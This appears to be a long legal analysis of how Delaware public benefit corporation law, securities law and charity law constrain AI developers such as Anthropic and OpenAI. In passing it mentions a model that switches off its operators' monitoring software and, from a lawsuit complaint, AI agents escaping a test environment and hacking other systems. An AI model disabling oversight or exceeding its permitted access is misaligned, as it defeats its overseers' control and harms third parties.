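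Two of the limits in this decision make it hard to treat a purpose clause as a promise not to sue. According to Hinckley Allen's *Delaware Court Decision Highlights That Covenants Not to Sue*, a waiver has to be specific and reasonable, and it may bind only sophisticated shareholders. A commitment to "the long-term benefit of humanity" is very vague. Many of an AI developer's shareholders are also people who bought a few shares through an app or employees who received stock as part of their pay, rather than venture capitalists with lawyers. Hinckley Allen mentions such employees as a group against which a waiver may fail.

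A PBC's directors can answer that a purpose clause changes their duty rather than waiving investors' right to enforce it. New Enterprise Associates had promised not to enforce duties that the directors in that case still owed. Investors in a PBC can still sue, subject to the minimum shareholding, but the duty they can enforce is the one the legislature defined in section 365. A charter applies to every share, whether a venture fund or an engineer holds it. The decision even helps the directors a little, since a court that lets a few investors adjust the duty of loyalty by private contract has less reason to distrust an adjustment that the legislature has authorised and the company has published.

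The limit on intentional harm still matters when directors use the mission as a pretext. For example, a board might announce a safety delay, wait for the share price to fall, grant itself options at the low price and then release the model unchanged. This would be much like what Fugue's directors allegedly did to their investors. Even if the minutes recorded concern for humanity, the directors would have had a personal interest in the delay, and neither section 365(b) nor the investors' acceptance of the purpose clause would protect them.

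## Which investor claims survive a purpose clause?

A purpose clause gives directors little help against an investor who isn't complaining about the mission. She can still sue over a director who gained personally, a board that failed to monitor a central danger, or a company that misled her about its safety work. A safety mission may even make it easier to accuse a board of poor monitoring.

### Directors who gain personally

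Suppose a public benefit corporation (PBC) that develops AI wants to pay $2 billion to a start-up that tests models for dangerous behaviour. The testing plainly serves the PBC's mission, but the PBC's chief executive, who is also a director, owns half of the start-up.

Section 365(b) of the Delaware Code protects only disinterested decisions, so it doesn't cover the vote of a public benefit corporation director who has a conflict of interest. The rule in section 365(c) that a failure to balance is not bad faith applies only "in the absence of a conflict of interest", and an exculpation clause doesn't cover disloyalty. She therefore generally has to prove that the deal was entirely fair, as a conflicted director of an ordinary company would.

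Under section 365(c), the director's stock in the developer doesn't by itself create a conflict of interest unless it would do so in an ordinary company. It might if she held a special class of stock that would profit from a merger while the common shares lost value. The rule doesn't cover stock in other companies, such as a rival or the testing start-up.

### What Delaware changed in 2025

Delaware made conflicted deals much easier to defend in March 2025, when its governor signed Senate Bill 21 (SB 21). Many people saw the act as an effort to keep companies that were thinking of leaving the state after recent court decisions, according to Cooley (2026).

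The act rewrote section 144, and Counsel Stack reproduces the current text. The chief executive now has three ways to protect the testing contract from both damages and a court order. She can disclose her stake and let the disinterested directors decide, as long as they act in good faith and without gross negligence. She can ask the disinterested shareholders to approve the contract in an informed vote. Or she can show that the contract is fair "as to the corporation and the corporation's stockholders".

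A benefit to humanity is not on this list. A judge is unlikely to accept that an overpriced contract is fair to a public benefit corporation if it advances the company's purpose. Her lawyers might argue this, but it would let directors overcharge their own company for good works.

SB 21 also makes it harder to challenge the independence of a listed company's directors. If the board has found that a director meets the stock exchange's independence rules, an investor needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show that the director has a conflict. The Court of Chancery first interpreted this rule in *Ayers v. Foley* in June 2026. As Bouchard, Darby and Lu explain in *Delaware's First Read on the DGCL Section 144 Safe Harbor*, the court also applied it when deciding whether a shareholder must ask the board to sue before bringing a derivative suit. Shared board seats and joint investments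 in sports teams were not enough to show that directors were too close to the chairman. But the directors who had set their own pay still had to defend it as fair.

Two months later, in *Dodiya v. Franklin*, the same court described conduct bad enough to lose the new protection. According to Sidley's *Strayed from the Path*, the chief executive of Whole Earth Brands allegedly leaked confidential information to his father, whose firm then bid for the company. The board learned of the leak and still let him see papers about the sale. The judge thought this could amount to reckless indifference but dismissed the claims against the five outside directors because of the exculpation clause. Only the chief executive and the executive chairman, who had his own ties to the buyer, remained in the case.

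Shareholders also challenged SB 21 itself in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*, arguing that the act unconstitutionally took away the Court of Chancery's power to grant remedies and that it could not apply to earlier deals. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments in February 2026 (Paul Weiss summarises the ruling). The act therefore covers earlier deals unless someone had sued over them by February 17, 2025.

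The new section 144 preserves people's existing rights to ask a court to stop a deal that was not approved in line with the company's charter or that violates an agreement with a government authority. OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general may be such an agreement. The provision does not create new rights to sue.

The definition of a controlling stockholder also matters, because it includes a stockholder with the right to choose a majority of the board, however little stock it owns. OpenAI's nonprofit appears to fit this definition. If the commercial company gave the nonprofit $5 billion of computing power, investors could demand proof that the gift was fair, unless a committee of disinterested directors or the other stockholders had approved it.

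The same rules cover any act that gives a controlling stockholder a "financial or other benefit" that the other stockholders don't share. An investor might argue that a costly safety delay gives the nonprofit such a benefit, since the nonprofit cares about the mission and she doesn't. This argument probably fails, because the mission is also in the commercial company's charter. If it succeeded, almost any sacrifice for the mission would count as self-dealing.

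### Boards that fail to monitor

Directors can also be disloyal by doing nothing. An investor who sues over this brings a Caremark claim, named after a 1996 Delaware case, and must show that the board either made no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system or had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. The directors must have been "conscious of the fact that they were not doing their jobs" (quoted in Goodwin 2019), so poor oversight alone is not enough. Such claims seldom reach trial. One about Meta did in July 2025, and CLS Blue Sky Blog describes it as perhaps the first Delaware trial of a Caremark claim involving a public company's director.

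The leading modern case arose from a 2015 listeria outbreak at Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker. The outbreak killed three people, and the company had to recall all its products, close all its plants and lay off more than a third of its staff (Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*). A shareholder, Jack Marchand, sued the directors. Managers had seen test reports of listeria in the plants, but Skadden (2019) notes that the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. The board also had no food safety committee.

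In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Blue Bell's directors argued that the company complied with food regulations and that managers regularly briefed them on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court replied that following regulations did not show that the board itself monitored food safety (Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019)). The briefings didn't show it either, because managers could choose whether to mention food safety. Leaving that choice to managers was not enough for a risk that was "essential and mission critical" (JD Supra). The court allowed the case to proceed but did not find the directors liable.

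Delaware judges have since applied the same reasoning to Boeing, whose board had no committee for aircraft safety and received no regular safety reports. In a case about McDonald's, they extended the duty of oversight to officers within their own areas of responsibility (The D&O Diary (2026)). An AI developer's head of safety who is an officer could owe it too.

### Does a safety mission add to the duty?

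In *Marchand*, "mission critical" means critical to the business, not to a mission in the charter. A company that sells little besides AI models resembles Blue Bell, since one disaster could ruin it. Gadinis (2026), in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, argues that lawsuits over harmful products are already making consumer safety a central risk for AI companies. His main example is a March 2026 case in which a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that had harmed a teenager. If he is right, Anthropic's directors would have to monitor product safety even if the company's charter allowed any lawful business.

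A purpose clause makes the investor's case easier. Directors would struggle to testify that they considered safety a side issue when their charter names "responsible development" as the company's purpose. The clause matters more at a large conglomerate than at a company that sells only AI, because without it a conglomerate's directors could more plausibly say that one product's dangers were not central.

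The clause might also widen the range of dangers a board has to monitor. Food and aircraft makers must follow detailed safety laws, but an AI developer may break no law if its model sometimes switches off its operators' monitoring software. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, suggests that the oversight duty can cover such risks if the company relies heavily on whatever is at risk and non-binding industry rules call for action. An investor could add that the charter calls for action too, and that the duty of loyalty first requires directors to keep the company within its charter. This argument is reasonable, but nobody knows whether a judge would accept it. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on any oversight claim about AI risk, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis's *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate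 AI Oversight Claims* (2026).

PBC directors who never asked about safety could not easily rely on section 365(b), because it protects informed decisions and they made none. They could more plausibly argue under section 365(c) that they had merely failed to balance the three interests, which doesn't count as bad faith. The investor would answer that the duty to monitor comes from ordinary company law, which also applies to PBCs, and not from the balancing requirement. The investor has the stronger argument, because otherwise Blue Bell's directors would have faced less legal risk for ignoring listeria if the company had been a PBC with a mission to feed people well.

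The added risk is small for a board that pays attention. Coleman, King and Janvier (2026), in *Operational AI Washing*, stress that Caremark concerns the board's process and does not make directors liable for flawed technology. They contrast two sets of minutes. The first records only that the chief technology officer gave an update and the board took no action, which does not protect the directors. In the second, directors question a backlog in testing, ask for written answers within 30 days and schedule a follow-up. Directors who did this and then released the model anyway would have met the duty, unless they knew the release was illegal.

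Board minutes have become more important since Delaware's SB 21, which also limited the records a shareholder can inspect before suing. She can normally get records on a statutory list, including board minutes and the papers directors received, but not emails. A safety team's warnings may therefore stay hidden if they never reached the board, but she can still point to minutes that contain no discussion of safety.

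### The suit against Alphabet's board

On November 11, 2026, Alphabet shareholder Phil Rosen filed a derivative suit of this kind in a federal court in California against 13 of the company's directors and executives, including Sundar Pichai, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. The suit is mainly about illegal conduct rather than dangerous models. No court has tested his allegations, and Alphabet had not responded by the end of November, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*.

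Rosen alleges that the defendants let Google train its AI on pirated books, scraped images, copied music and recordings of people's voices, while describing this work to investors as "responsible AI". He accuses them of breaching their fiduciary duties, profiting unjustly and breaking federal rules on proxy statements, the documents that shareholders receive before they vote. He also alleges that Alphabet overpaid for the $169.6 billion of its own shares it bought between April 2023 and November 2025, because the market didn't know about the legal risk. In the complaint, he alleges that the board ignored red flags amid a "tidal wave of litigation" (Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*).

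Alphabet's charter contains no mission, so Rosen relies on the company's public statements and on the rule that directors may not knowingly break the law for profit. Relying on that rule could be a problem, because the legality of training on copyrighted work is still disputed. He also says that the defendants knew or should have known what Google was doing, but a Caremark claim requires actual knowledge, and "should have known" describes carelessness.

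A purpose clause would not have helped Alphabet's directors here, because directors of a public benefit corporation may not knowingly break the law either. Rosen might also have quoted the clause alongside the other documents.

Rosen seeks damages for Alphabet and wants the court to change how the board oversees compliance with copyright and privacy law. The oversight changes may be the more realistic goal. In 2025, Alphabet agreed to create a board committee on risk and compliance as part of a proposed settlement of an earlier suit about ignored warnings.

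### Misleading statements

Federal securities law protects people who buy and sell stock, whatever the directors' duties are. Under Rule 10b-5, the main antifraud rule, an investor can sue if a company knowingly or recklessly misled her about an important fact and she lost money as a result. Any damages go to her. A purpose clause is no defence, because a statement can be misleading however good the company's aims are.

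Judges dismiss claims about "puffery", meaning praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Gadinis gives the example of Tesla, which had called its technology "absurdly safe" and "superhuman". A federal court held in 2024 that investors could not sue over such words, and an appeals court agreed in December 2025.

Cruise, General Motors' driverless car unit, said it had taken the human "out of the loop". The judge let investors' claim over that statement proceed because the statement could be tested, and remote operators had reportedly intervened every four or five miles. But the same judge dismissed claims about the words "fully driverless", so companies can't always predict which statements are safe.

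The invented examples below show how this might apply to an AI developer.

| Statement | Could investors sue over it? |
|---|---|
| "We develop AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" | Almost certainly not, because it is too vague to test |
| "Our board reviews every major model before release" | Yes, if the board had skipped one |
| "Outside testers found that our model gives no serious help with weapons" | Yes, if the company knew they had found the opposite |
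| "Our next model will be out in June" | Possibly, if managers already knew it would be late |

A purpose clause belongs in the first row. A company that repeats the clause is also quoting its charter accurately, even if the board has neglected the purpose. An investor would do better to challenge specific claims about how the company carries out its purpose.

The last row resembles a suit that an investor filed against Alphabet in October 2026. Pichai had told a conference in May that Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive the following month. The complaint alleges that he failed to disclose disappointing training results and the long delay they would cause, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Lawsuit Says Company Misled Investors About Gemini 3.5 Pro Launch* (2026). No court has tested these allegations either.

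The same thing could happen to a PBC that delays a model for safety. Section 365(b) would protect the directors' decision to wait, but not a chief executive who saw the alarming test results and then told investors that the launch was on schedule.

A stock market listing adds to this risk. A listed company has far more investors, who can sue together when the share price falls, and its chief executive and finance chief must certify its annual reports. But the antifraud rules apply to private companies too. In April 2025, US authorities accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising $42 million by claiming that AI handled orders that contract workers were filling by hand.

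A specific safety claim in Anthropic's prospectus carries more legal risk than the same sentence in an earlier blog post. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, people who bought stock in an offering can sue over an important false statement in the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, without proving that anyone meant to mislead them. Federal law protects some predictions by listed companies if they come with proper warnings, but this protection doesn't cover an initial public offering.

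These rules give developers a reason to be vague. A company that publishes detailed test results gives investors something to check and sue over, which a mission statement alone does not. Gadinis finds that Microsoft and Alphabet put most of their detail about AI safety in voluntary reports, which the antifraud rules still cover. Meta publishes much less, and its 2025 annual report covered the risks of AI in a single sentence. The rules also don't require caution, so a developer that openly told investors it would release models before testing them would be complying with securities law.

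### Claims by outsiders

A purpose clause sets terms between a company, its directors and its shareholders, so the company can't use it as a defence against anyone else. For example, OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity is no defence in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025. In that case, a family alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o in ways that made users psychologically dependent on it, and that the company overrode its safety team's request for more testing time so that it could launch before a competitor.

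Competition law applies to mission-driven companies too. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. A purpose clause may allow a company's board to delay its own model, but it can't authorise rivals to agree on a delay.

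## Who can sue when directors neglect the purpose?

Only shareholders can sue the directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) for failing to balance profit against its mission, and only if they hold a minimum amount of stock. Users, employees without stock and the public cannot bring this claim, although attorneys general have some powers. Anthropic's stock market listing cut the minimum for its shareholders from billions of dollars' worth of stock to $2 million. Many more of them can now sue, but they have little to gain, and a judge is unlikely to do more than tell the board to reconsider.

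### The minimum stake

Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, plaintiffs can bring "any action to enforce the balancing requirement" only if they own at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they must own either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

Open Casebook notes that Delaware sets no such threshold for derivative suits in ordinary companies, so one share is enough. The legislature presumably worried about nuisance suits, since nearly every decision a PBC makes disappoints someone whose interests the board must balance.

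In 2019 the Delaware Code required a minimum stake only for shareholders bringing a derivative suit. A smaller shareholder could therefore argue that she could enforce the balance by suing directly, in her own name. The 2020 amendments closed this gap by extending the threshold to individual suits and "any other type of action".

The threshold still applies only to the balancing requirement. A PBC shareholder with a single share can sue over a conflicted deal or a board that ignored a central danger, just as she could in an ordinary company. She could probably also ask a court to make the board issue its two-yearly public benefit statement, because section 366 requires the company to give stockholders that statement and sets no minimum holding. If a charter puts the mission first on some subject, as OpenAI's does on safety and security, she could argue that she is enforcing the charter rather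 than the balancing requirement.

### The arithmetic at Anthropic

In May 2026 Anthropic was still private and was valued at $965 billion, the figure in the headline of Inter Capital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. Two per cent of that is $19.3 billion, which hardly any investor could reach alone. Google could, if it holds the roughly 14% stake that The State of AI, an industry website, attributes to it. But Google also competes with Anthropic, so a judge might question its motives if it sued to slow Anthropic down.

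In November Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). A 2% stake would now be worth $30 billion, so the $2 million alternative applies. At $83 a share, that is 24,097 shares, or about one 750,000th of the company.

For any listed company worth more than $100 million, the $2 million figure is the lower one, because 2% of the shares would be worth more than that. A plaintiff would need 40,000 shares if Anthropic's stock fell to $50, but only 12,500 if it rose to $160. Under Section 367, the value of her shares matters only on the day she sues, so a later fall in the price should not end her case.

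Plaintiffs can also pool their holdings, because the statute counts what they own "individually or collectively". At the offering price, a hundred employees with 241 shares each would qualify, as would 2,410 retail investors with ten shares each. All of them would have to join the case as plaintiffs, because shares held by supporters who don't join aren't counted.

MPower's shareholders pooled their stock in this way. The eleven plaintiffs in Cook's case included several investment funds, some individuals and Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE exam. Their combined stake was far above 2%, so nobody had reason to dispute that they met the threshold.

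### Who could sue Anthropic now

Pension funds, index funds and many wealthy individuals could easily own $2 million of Anthropic stock. An advocacy group with a large budget could also buy that much and sell it after the case, so it would lose money on the shares only if their price fell.

The group would have to buy its shares before the act it wants to sue over. Under section 367, plaintiffs must also meet the usual conditions for derivative suits, including section 327's requirement that a shareholder owned stock at the time of the act she complains about. If the group bought its shares after the board had released a dangerous model, it could not bring a derivative suit over that release.

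Employees who own stock are in some ways better placed to sue. An engineer who joined Anthropic early may have enough shares to sue alone, and she is far more likely than an outside investor to know if the board ignored a safety report. Options and unvested stock awards wouldn't help her reach the threshold, since section 367 counts only shares plaintiffs own. She would also be suing the people who run her employer, and much of her wealth would probably be in its stock.

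Shareholders can normally vote directors out instead of suing. At Anthropic, outside shareholders have little power to do this, because the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general matters and a trust can appoint most of the directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). If an outside investor thinks the board has abandoned the mission, a lawsuit may be the only formal way to object that doesn't depend on the founders or the trust.

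### Why investors have little reason to sue

Suppose Anthropic's board releases a model without discussing what it might do to the public, and a shareholder sues to have the model withdrawn for three months. If she wins, the company loses $4 billion in sales. A shareholder with $2 million of stock bears about $5,300 of that loss, while an investor with 14% bears $560 million. The big investors, who can best afford lawyers, therefore have the strongest reason to want the case to fail.

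A small shareholder would gain nothing on her shares by suing, though she also risks almost nothing on them. Any damages would go to the company, and there may be none, because directors who neglect the mission for profit have usually made the company richer. The people harmed are outside the company and aren't parties to the case.

This also makes it hard to find a lawyer. Lawyers who bring shareholder suits are usually paid a share of whatever the case recovers. A judge can award them a fee for winning something other than money, such as a change in how the board works, but relying on such a fee is much riskier for them than suing over a badly priced merger.

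The investor that would most plausibly sue to enforce the mission is a pension fund that owns shares across the whole market. James McRitchie argued that Meta's directors should consider such investors' losses on their other holdings, but he lost because Meta is an ordinary company. A PBC's directors must weigh the interests of people and businesses that the company materially affects. If an AI model damaged hundreds of other companies in the fund's portfolio, the fund would have a financial motive to sue, and its PBC stock would give it standing. It would be suing as a PBC shareholder who wanted the board to balance those interests properly, since the directors owe it no duty as an owner of the other companies.

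Even this fund might prefer to sell its shares or complain in private. Koh, a professor of business law, considers how the law might enforce a duty on directors to pursue a corporate purpose. He concludes that the answer is probably neither classic shareholder suits nor state enforcement.

### What a successful plaintiff could get

Since directors without a conflict of interest would almost never owe damages for failing to balance the three interests, a plaintiff would mostly be asking for a court order. A judge could declare that the board had not balanced them and tell it to decide again. The directors could then briefly discuss the public's interests, record the discussion and reach the same decision.

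The judge would have to decide how much weight the public deserved to go further, and the statute gives no guidance on that. Timing is also a problem. MPower's shareholders asked for damages and an injunction, but dropped the injunction request at a hearing in April 2026, more than a year after the company had signed the financing.

A plaintiff might gain more from the process of suing than from a judgment. If her case survived a motion to dismiss, her lawyers could demand internal emails and question directors under oath, and the board might settle to avoid this. It could agree to set up a safety committee, publish its biennial statement or let an outside laboratory test its models. In one settlement, Alphabet agreed to create a risk and compliance committee, although that case was not about a mission.

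To reach that stage, she would need specific facts, most likely from the board's minutes. A shareholder below the threshold might have trouble getting the minutes for this purpose, because the company could object that she wants to investigate a claim she can't bring.

### People who own no stock

Under section 365(b) of the Delaware Code, people cannot sue a PBC's directors for neglecting its purpose merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct, since the directors owe them no duty on that basis. The directors must consider these people, but they owe the duty to do so to the company and its shareholders.

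The legislature had an obvious reason not to let beneficiaries sue. Anthropic's purpose names humanity as the beneficiary, so everyone alive would have a claim against its directors, and many would want opposite things. One group might sue to stop work on a model that could help with weapons research, while patients sued to speed that work up because the model could find new drugs.

As a result, the people with the most reason to enforce the purpose can't do so. A safety researcher with no stock who watches the board ignore her report may resign, speak publicly or go to a regulator, but she can't ask a court to make the directors balance the competing interests. Neither can a user, or a hospital whose computers an attacker broke into with the model's help. Any rights they have under other laws, such as the right to sue over a defective product, don't depend on the developer having a mission.

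Nonprofits that own no stock have developed other ways to pressure companies. *Engines of External Governance* (2026) lists lobbying for legislation, litigation, shareholder proposals, voluntary standards and shaming campaigns. It finds that these groups helped bring about benefit corporation laws. However, they have no right to enforce Delaware's law unless they buy shares.

### The suit against five AI developers

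On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court in San Francisco. The four advocacy groups want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). In its announcement of the suit, Public Citizen describes the target as advanced systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks.

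The groups are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which opened the case, begins with an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents escaped their test environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. It says OpenAI took days to notice. It then lists other incidents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database.

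The complaint then quotes the developers' own leaders on the dangers. Dario Amodei put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Elon Musk compared developing it to "summoning the demon". The groups argue that companies which believe this and can't reliably control their models should not build stronger ones, and they write that "Defendants must be stopped".

This opening argument uses executives' statements about risk and does not rely on any developer's mission. It includes no accusation that Anthropic or OpenAI broke a promise to benefit humanity. This may be partly because Google and Meta made no such promise in their charters, so a case built on purpose clauses would not apply to all five companies.

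There is also a legal reason to leave the missions out. Delaware law requires Anthropic's directors to balance certain interests, but section 367 allows only shareholders with enough stock to sue to enforce that requirement. If the groups had called it "unlawful" for Anthropic to release a model without balancing those interests, their claim would have looked very much like such a suit. A California judge would probably not let people who own no shares get around Delaware's rule by suing under a different statute.

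Anthropic's stock market filings were more useful to the groups. Two days before they sued, Anthropic amended its registration statement, and the complaint quotes its warning about "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident". According to the complaint, Anthropic warned that the harm could exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. Companies publish such warnings mainly so that investors can't later claim nobody told them, but the groups, which aren't investors, used this one as evidence.

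The groups still have to show that they have standing under California law. Since 2004, private plaintiffs suing under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's highest court held that an organisation can meet this test by spending its own resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission. The groups may therefore be able to use their own missions to establish standing, although the developers' missions don't give them standing. Persuading a judge to stop five of the world's largest AI programmes will be much harder, because judges tend to leave decisions of that size to legislators.

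### The record so far

Nobody seems to have published a count of lawsuits against listed PBCs, so the best evidence comes from lawyers who follow the subject. Alexander and colleagues' *M&A Under Delaware's Public Benefit Corporation Statute* (2014) reported that no directly relevant case law had emerged, so it used three hypothetical disputes to discuss how courts might rule. In 2026 Weil still described decisions on the duties of PBC directors and officers as scarce.

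The shareholders in the MPower case complained only about their own financial interests, so Cook's ruling didn't enforce a public benefit. MPower was also a private company. As far as the published record shows, no Delaware court has ordered a PBC to pursue its stated benefit or found its directors liable for ignoring it. Many other states provide a special enforcement proceeding for benefit corporations, but Delaware does not.

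The lack of cases could mean that boards take their missions seriously, that shareholders don't care, or that lawyers think such suits are hopeless, and the record doesn't show which. Most PBCs have also been private, so shareholders needed 2% of the shares to sue, and investors with that much often have a board seat and can complain there. Disputes that settle quietly produce no ruling.

Anthropic's listing is a better test of whether the 2% rule is what prevents lawsuits over the balance. Many people and funds can now meet the threshold, and the company's decisions attract more attention than a student lender's. If its board plainly ignored the mission and still nobody sued, it would be hard to keep blaming the rule.

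### Broad wording or a testable promise

A plaintiff who gets past all this still has to show that the directors breached something, and that depends on how the founders wrote the purpose. Suppose they choose a broad clause:

> The specific public benefit of the Corporation is to develop artificial intelligence for the good of humanity.

They could instead write a promise that somebody can check:

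> The Corporation shall not release a new AI model until the laboratory named in this certificate has confirmed in writing that the model gives no substantial help in making biological weapons.

Suppose the board releases a model that no outsider has tested. Under the broad clause, a shareholder needs $2 million of stock and evidence that the directors failed to balance competing interests. The directors will answer that millions of people benefit from having the model sooner. If the minutes show that they considered the risks, the shareholder will lose.

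Under the testable clause, she only has to show that the laboratory never sent its letter. She doesn't need $2 million of stock, because she is enforcing an express limit on what the company may do, not the directors' duty to balance interests. If she sues before the release, a judge can stop it under section 124. The directors can't rely on section 365(b), which protects decisions about how to balance those interests. If they knew about the testable clause, an exculpation clause may not protect them from damages.

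The broad clause is more useful to directors who want to be careful. Suppose the laboratory approves a model, but the board discovers that the model is very good at breaking into banks and delays its release for six months. If an investor sued, the directors could rely on the broad clause, which plainly covers their concern. The testable clause would not help them, because it concerns only biological weapons. If the company is a PBC, they could still cite the banks' customers as people its conduct materially affects. In an ordinary company, they would need a commercial reason for the delay.

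Another drawback of the testable clause, as is usual with precise limits, is that only a charter amendment can update it. If the laboratory closed, the company could release nothing until the charter was amended. Directors might also come to think that the laboratory's letter fulfils their responsibility, and release a model that passed the test but was dangerous in some other way.

Lawyers disagree about whether precise or vague wording serves a board better. Cooley tells companies to define their public benefit precisely, because directors with a vague or aspirational purpose will find it harder to show whose interests they considered and why. Cooley also warns that the benefits named in the charter will "define the standard to which directors are accountable". A cautious director might therefore prefer vague wording. For now, vague wording looks safer for a board, because MPower's directors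 won without showing that they had considered anyone in particular.

A vague mission is a worse choice for the public. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, an opinion article, complains that the missions of OpenAI and Anthropic are vague enough to justify almost anything, including conduct that endangers people. That goes a little too far, since no reading of "the benefit of humanity" would cover a model built to help terrorists. But the phrase would cover nearly every decision a board is likely to face.

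A charter can state a broad purpose, which protects careful directors, and also set a few precise limits to bind directors who are careless. The board then loses its discretion on the points those limits cover, and investors have to accept that a missing letter could hold up a product worth billions. Neither Anthropic's stated purpose nor OpenAI's contains limits of this kind.

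## Who can hold OpenAI to its mission?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can take OpenAI's nonprofit to court if it neglects its mission. They have this power because OpenAI began as a charity, and they don't need to own stock to use it. They have less power over the commercial company that builds the models, which they can influence mainly through the nonprofit and through promises OpenAI made to the two states in October 2025. No court has yet decided how firmly any of this binds OpenAI. In May 2026 a jury found that Elon Musk had sued too late, and the lawsuit California filed that November relies on laws that apply to any business.

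### What charity law adds

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., now called the OpenAI Foundation. According to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, the nonprofit's articles state the mission that the PBC now shares and rule out advancing "the private gain of any person". The nonprofit also registered as a charity in California, as OpenAI (2017) shows.

A charity's directors must use its money and other assets for its stated purpose. If donors give $10 million for a children's hospital, the directors can't keep the money or build an opera house with it. The most important asset of OpenAI's nonprofit was its control of the commercial company, and the open letter argued that giving up this control would be both outside the nonprofit's legal powers (ultra vires) and a breach of the directors' duties.

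Humanity can't sue the directors of a PBC or a charity for neglecting its interests, but a public official can sue on behalf of a charity's beneficiaries. In Delaware, that official is the attorney general, who represents "all of humanity" in OpenAI's case, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. California's attorney general is legally responsible for protecting charitable assets and checking that charities follow their articles of incorporation, including nonprofits incorporated elsewhere that do business in the state.

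Attorneys general choose which cases to bring, and they consider other interests besides humanity's. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General mentions the company's thousands of jobs and its contribution of over a billion dollars a year to the state's economy. OpenAI's first commitment in the memorandum is to keep its headquarters in California.

### The restructuring

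Until 2025 the nonprofit managed OpenAI's commercial arm, whose operating agreement ranked the mission above profit. The attorneys general could therefore question the nonprofit's directors about almost any business decision.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end this arrangement. A new PBC would run the business, while the nonprofit would hold a minority stake and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had been reviewing the plans since October, and she hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse them.

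Opposition grew in the spring, when the *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), from a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, accused OpenAI of letting charitable assets be diverted for private profit. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. By then OpenAI had changed the plan, announcing on May 5 that the nonprofit would stay in control of the PBC.

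The nonprofit's "control" over the company would be more limited than the word suggests. The letter Not For Private Gain (2025) pointed out that a controlling shareholder can usually choose directors but can't tell them how to decide, and that directors chosen by a charity would still owe a PBC's ordinary duty to balance competing interests. The attorneys general supervise only the nonprofit's board, so they would lose any power that board lost.

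In September, both attorneys general warned OpenAI about safety after the deaths of several young people who had used its chatbot. They wrote that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that they would enforce it (MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025)). The following month, they agreed not to oppose the restructuring. California's memorandum is dated October 27. Delaware approved the PBC's charter the next day, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*.

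Not For Private Gain compared the result with what came before and with OpenAI's original plan:

| | Before | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What does the nonprofit control? | Management of the company | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's votes | Appointments to the board, and safety and security decisions |
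| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No, apart from those powers |
| What is its financial stake? | About 2%, plus all profits above investors' caps | Reportedly about 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if their value rises tenfold |

### Who chooses the directors

The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. These powers come from a special class of shares, Class N, and last as long as the Foundation holds those shares. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written consent to change the mission, sell material assets or, with a few exceptions, create other stock that carries a vote on directors.

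Investors can help remove directors but can't appoint them. Under the PBC's charter, a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can remove directors, though shareholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes matched the stakes of October 2025 and the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining votes would have to support it. If the removal succeeded, the Foundation would appoint the replacement and could choose someone with the same views.

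A more serious weakness is the overlap between the two boards. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, reports that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors are also directors of the PBC. If the PBC's board rushed out a dangerous model to beat a rival, the Foundation's remedy would be to dismiss the directors responsible, but those directors would hold nine of the eleven votes on whether to do it.

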